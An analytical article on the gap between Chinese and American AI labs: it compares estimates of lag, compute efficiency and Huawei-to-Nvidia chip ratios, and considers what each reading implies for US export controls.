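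Tang Jie of the Chinese lab Zhipu AI has said that the gap with American labs may be widening. Epoch AI quotes him in support of its forecast that the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. One reason it gives is that frontier companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their research. That could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

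Benchmarks may also make the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI notes that models trained on another model's answers are more likely to do well on a particular set of tests without being equally good elsewhere. It also expects that frontier companies could keep their strongest models for themselves or selected customers. An evaluator who can test only released models would then compare a Chinese lab's best model with a weaker model from an American lab.

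With CAISI's eight-month lag and the same twentyfold compute gap, the formula makes Chinese labs 3.3 times as efficient as American ones if yearly progress is threefold, or 2.1 times if it is sixfold. Brockman's four-month lag would make them 8.1 or 6.4 times as efficient. However, the twentyfold gap is for DeepSeek, while the lags are for Moonshot or Chinese models in general. An eightfold lead in methods is also hard to believe, because Chinese labs publish so much of their work and American labs are free to copy it. More likely, the lag estimate is too short, the compute ratio is wrong, or the Chinese models got part of their ability from American ones.

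### Exponential View's estimate

Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much intelligence from each unit of compute as simple scaling laws would predict. They made the estimate after a week in China, where they and other American writers and researchers visited 14 AI and robotics labs.

Azhar and Petrovic start by comparing the two countries' total usable AI compute. In 2023, the United States had about three times as much as China, and nearly all of the American compute went into training. By early 2026, the United States had almost eight times as much. China's total at the end of 2025 was about equal to America's two years earlier. Azhar and Petrovic assume that about half of China's compute serves customers, which leaves Chinese labs with roughly the training compute that American labs had in mid-2023. If more compute were the only way to get a better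 model, Chinese models should be at least two years behind. The measured lag is much shorter, and they attribute the difference to efficiency.

We can get their range of four to seven from these figures. If American compute grew eightfold in the two years to the end of 2025, it grew about 2.8-fold a year. With CAISI's lag of eight months, Chinese models at the end of 2025 were as good as American ones from about April 2025. By then, American compute had been growing for 16 months since the end of 2023, or 22 months since mid-2023:

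$$8^{16/24} = 4.0 \qquad\qquad 8^{22/24} \approx 6.7$$

Azhar and Petrovic may have worked it out differently, but this calculation reproduces their result. It shows that they are comparing Chinese labs at the end of 2025 with American labs eight months earlier. A multiplier of four to seven means that the Chinese labs needed a quarter to a seventh of the compute that the American labs had needed for equally good models.

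American labs also improved their training efficiency during those eight months. Azhar and Petrovic state that their baseline treats training efficiency as roughly constant, so any lab that kept up with the field would beat it. If efficiency triples each year, American methods improved about 2.1-fold in eight months, which reduces the Chinese advantage over the current frontier to a factor of between 1.9 and 3.2. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the factor is between 1.2 and 2.0. If it grows tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the factor is between 0.9 and 1.4, and neither side is clearly ahead.

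The estimate also includes whatever Chinese labs gained by training on American models' outputs. Epoch AI thinks this could have reduced the compute they needed severalfold, and a threefold reduction could account for all of the remaining advantage.

Another weak point is that the upper figure of 6.7 assumes half of China's compute served customers in 2025, while almost all of America's still went into training. American companies were serving customers too, and Microsoft and Anthropic have said that a lack of compute cost them revenue. If American companies also used half of their compute to serve customers by April 2025, the 6.7 falls to about 3.4.

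It isn't certain that China used half, either. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese services processed about 9,000 trillion tokens a month by February 2026, compared with 4,000 trillion for the main Western providers. The translators in 虎嗅网 point out that this is 300 trillion a day, while China's National Data Bureau reported just over 140 trillion a day for March. If Chinese labs used less compute to serve customers than Azhar and Petrovic assume, they had more for training, and their models are less impressive given the compute used to train them.

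On the other hand, the national comparison omits how each country's compute is divided among companies. Five companies dominate training compute in the United States, while China's smaller total is split among many more, including the food-delivery company Meituan. A single Chinese lab may therefore have much less than an eighth of its American rival's compute, which would fit Liang's figure of a twentieth. A lab that keeps up with so little compute must be more efficient than the national average suggests.

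National totals may be more useful for judging the trend. If the lag stays the same while the leader's compute advantage grows from threefold to eightfold, the challenger's relative efficiency must have improved by a factor of 8/3, or about 2.7. This holds for any constant rate of progress, whichever side was more efficient at the start. But Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap has not changed much, and explains the steady lag that way. A constant lag could therefore mean that Chinese labs have become much more efficient relative to American ones or that their relative efficiency hasn't changed, depending on whether the compute gap grew.

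Azhar and Petrovic also point to prices. DeepSeek charges $0.43 for a million input tokens and $0.87 for a million output tokens with V4-Pro. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which they consider comparable in some respects, costs 11 times as much for input and 28 times as much for output. The Chinese prices aren't necessarily subsidised, since Zhipu AI claims a gross margin of 50% and MiniMax one of 70%. But this is evidence about the cost of serving models, not training them. When an investor reminded Liang of his claim that Chinese models were certainly more efficient, he answered that Chinese costs should be lower because American labs have no need to economise and so don't develop the skill.

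### Four Huawei chips for one from Nvidia

A compute multiplier doesn't include chip efficiency, where Chinese labs are also at a disadvantage because American export controls stop them from buying Nvidia's best products. Liang told the investors that four Huawei cards do the work of one Nvidia card and that Huawei is about two years behind.

He seems to have been comparing Huawei's Ascend 950 with Nvidia's GB300. He said DeepSeek would need 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s to train a model as large as the biggest American ones, not counting chips for research. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, which he equated with 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸國產AI晶片落後美兩年 DeepSeek梁文鋒：卡在產能不夠*. All of these figures use the same four-to-one ratio, so they don't confirm it.

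A ratio between chips means little unless the workload is specified. OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* points out that Liang didn't say whether he meant training, answering users or some particular task. He also didn't name the chip variant. Huawei planned to release the 950PR, for some stages of answering users, in the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT, for training, in the fourth. If Liang tested only the 950PR, his ratio may not apply to training.

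Azhar and Petrovic's figures suggest that the size of Nvidia's lead over Huawei could depend heavily on the workload. They consider Huawei's 950PR roughly equal to Nvidia's H100 from 2022. They write that a rack of 72 GB300 chips answers users in real time 30 times as fast as a comparable H100 cluster, but that each chip has only 3.6 times the memory of an H100. If a 950PR matches an H100 in both respects, Nvidia leads Huawei by a factor of 3.6 in memory per chip and about 30 in real-time serving, though neither figure measures training speed.

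Someone who confuses the two kinds of efficiency can get the sign of the gap wrong. Suppose a Chinese lab is 12 months behind and trains with a twentieth of the leader's operations, all on Huawei cards. If it takes four Huawei cards to match one of the leader's, the lab needs a fifth as many cards as the leader. Counted in operations, the lab is 1.3 times as efficient as the leader, as in the first calculation above. An analyst who treats the cards as equal would find only a fivefold compute gap and conclude that the lab is about a third as efficient as the leader. That analyst would be mistaking the weakness of the chips for a weakness in the lab's methods.

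The handicap grows over time because Huawei's cards become uneconomic sooner. Liang would write off an Nvidia card over five years and a Huawei card over at most three, since older Huawei cards use too much electricity. Maintaining the capacity of one Nvidia card for 15 years would take three Nvidia cards or 20 Huawei cards, a ratio of 6.7 to one rather than four to one. He still thinks Huawei's large systems can replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 at a somewhat higher price.

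He thinks the real bottleneck is production. According to Azhar and Petrovic, Huawei plans to ship 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, about a tenth as many chips as Nvidia shipped in 2025. If one Nvidia chip matches four of Huawei's, those shipments would provide about a fortieth of the computing power of Nvidia's. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since some of the chips Nvidia shipped were older models with a smaller lead over Huawei's.

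Liang expects doubts about Huawei's software to disappear within a year. According to Zhang's account of the minutes, DeepSeek's programming tools for Huawei's chips lose only 1% to 2% of performance. But the 16,000 cards are too few to train DeepSeek's next model, and Liang presented them mainly as a way to help Huawei improve its software. The investors asked more about training on Chinese chips than about anything else, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes Liang's answers as cautiously optimistic but short on specifics.

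### What each reading implies for export controls

If Chinese labs are now more efficient than American ones, opponents of export controls can argue that the controls have produced a stronger rival. Azhar and Petrovic take this view and compare Chinese labs with Toyota, which learned to build better cars more cheaply because steel and capital were scarce in Japan. The Asia Society article adds that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed while Washington was tightening the controls, so a lead that depends on withholding chips won't last.

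Supporters can use the same efficiency figures to argue for stricter controls, since an efficient lab gets more out of every chip it receives. Under the assumptions above, with a twentyfold compute gap and threefold progress, a Chinese lab that is eight months behind would be about five months ahead if it had as much compute as the leader.

Suppose instead that Chinese labs are less efficient and 18 months behind. With equal compute, they would still be nearly five months behind. Opponents of export controls could argue that chip sales would then be less dangerous than the US government fears, but supporters could reply that most of the American lead would still be gone.

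Under either reading, the shortage of compute sets the Chinese lab back 13 months, because the formula treats compute and efficiency as independent. It therefore leaves out how a chip shortage affects efficiency, which matters more for policy. If the shortage forces labs to find better methods, chip controls lose part of their effect. But if labs can't run the experiments that lead to better methods, the controls reduce both their compute and their efficiency gains.

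There is some evidence for both effects. Epoch AI argues that labs with little compute have more reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, whereas a frontier lab loses much more from a failed gamble because its runs are so large. DeepSeek, for example, developed multi-head latent attention with limited compute, and Moonshot, Zhipu and Ant Group adopted the method within about a year. On the other hand, every Chinese lab that Azhar and Petrovic visited said it lacked compute, which means fewer experiments and smaller models. Liang also blamed the remaining gap in talent on having too few chips for experiments. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, two of the companies with the most compute, developed transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

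Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes China's focus on efficiency to limited access to capital as well as compute, and to Beijing's priorities. Chinese AI start-ups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, while American ones raised $285 billion, 23 times as much. Even if Washington dropped every restriction, Chinese labs couldn't buy as many chips as their American competitors, so export controls caused only part of the 13 months.

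Chinese companies also get around the export controls by using data centres in Malaysia and Singapore, and smugglers have probably brought tens of thousands of powerful Nvidia chips into China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In ChinaTalk's reading of the minutes, Liang said that other Chinese companies needed Huawei's cards more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". An outsider who counts only legal purchases will therefore underestimate Chinese compute and overestimate Chinese efficiency.

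Controls on chips may also have different effects from controls on the machines that make them. Liang said that Chinese chips would struggle to replace Nvidia's in a normal market, but that everyone has to use them when Nvidia's aren't available. Controls on chip sales thus give Huawei customers it might not otherwise have. But Huawei can't make enough chips for them, partly because of the controls on equipment. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* explains that the best memory chips in Huawei's processors mostly come from abroad, bought or smuggled, and that better tools would have helped the Chinese manufacturer CXMT make its own.

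A single excellent model is weak evidence about any of these policies. Gregory Allen told Congress that the claim that controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI had some merit, but he rejected the conclusion that nobody needs large numbers of advanced chips, because the cost DeepSeek reported for V3 left out hundreds of earlier experiments. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still build a flagship product, but it can't make many units, and its costs are higher. By this argument, controls could barely delay China's best model and still greatly limit how many people can use it and how many other models Chinese labs can train.
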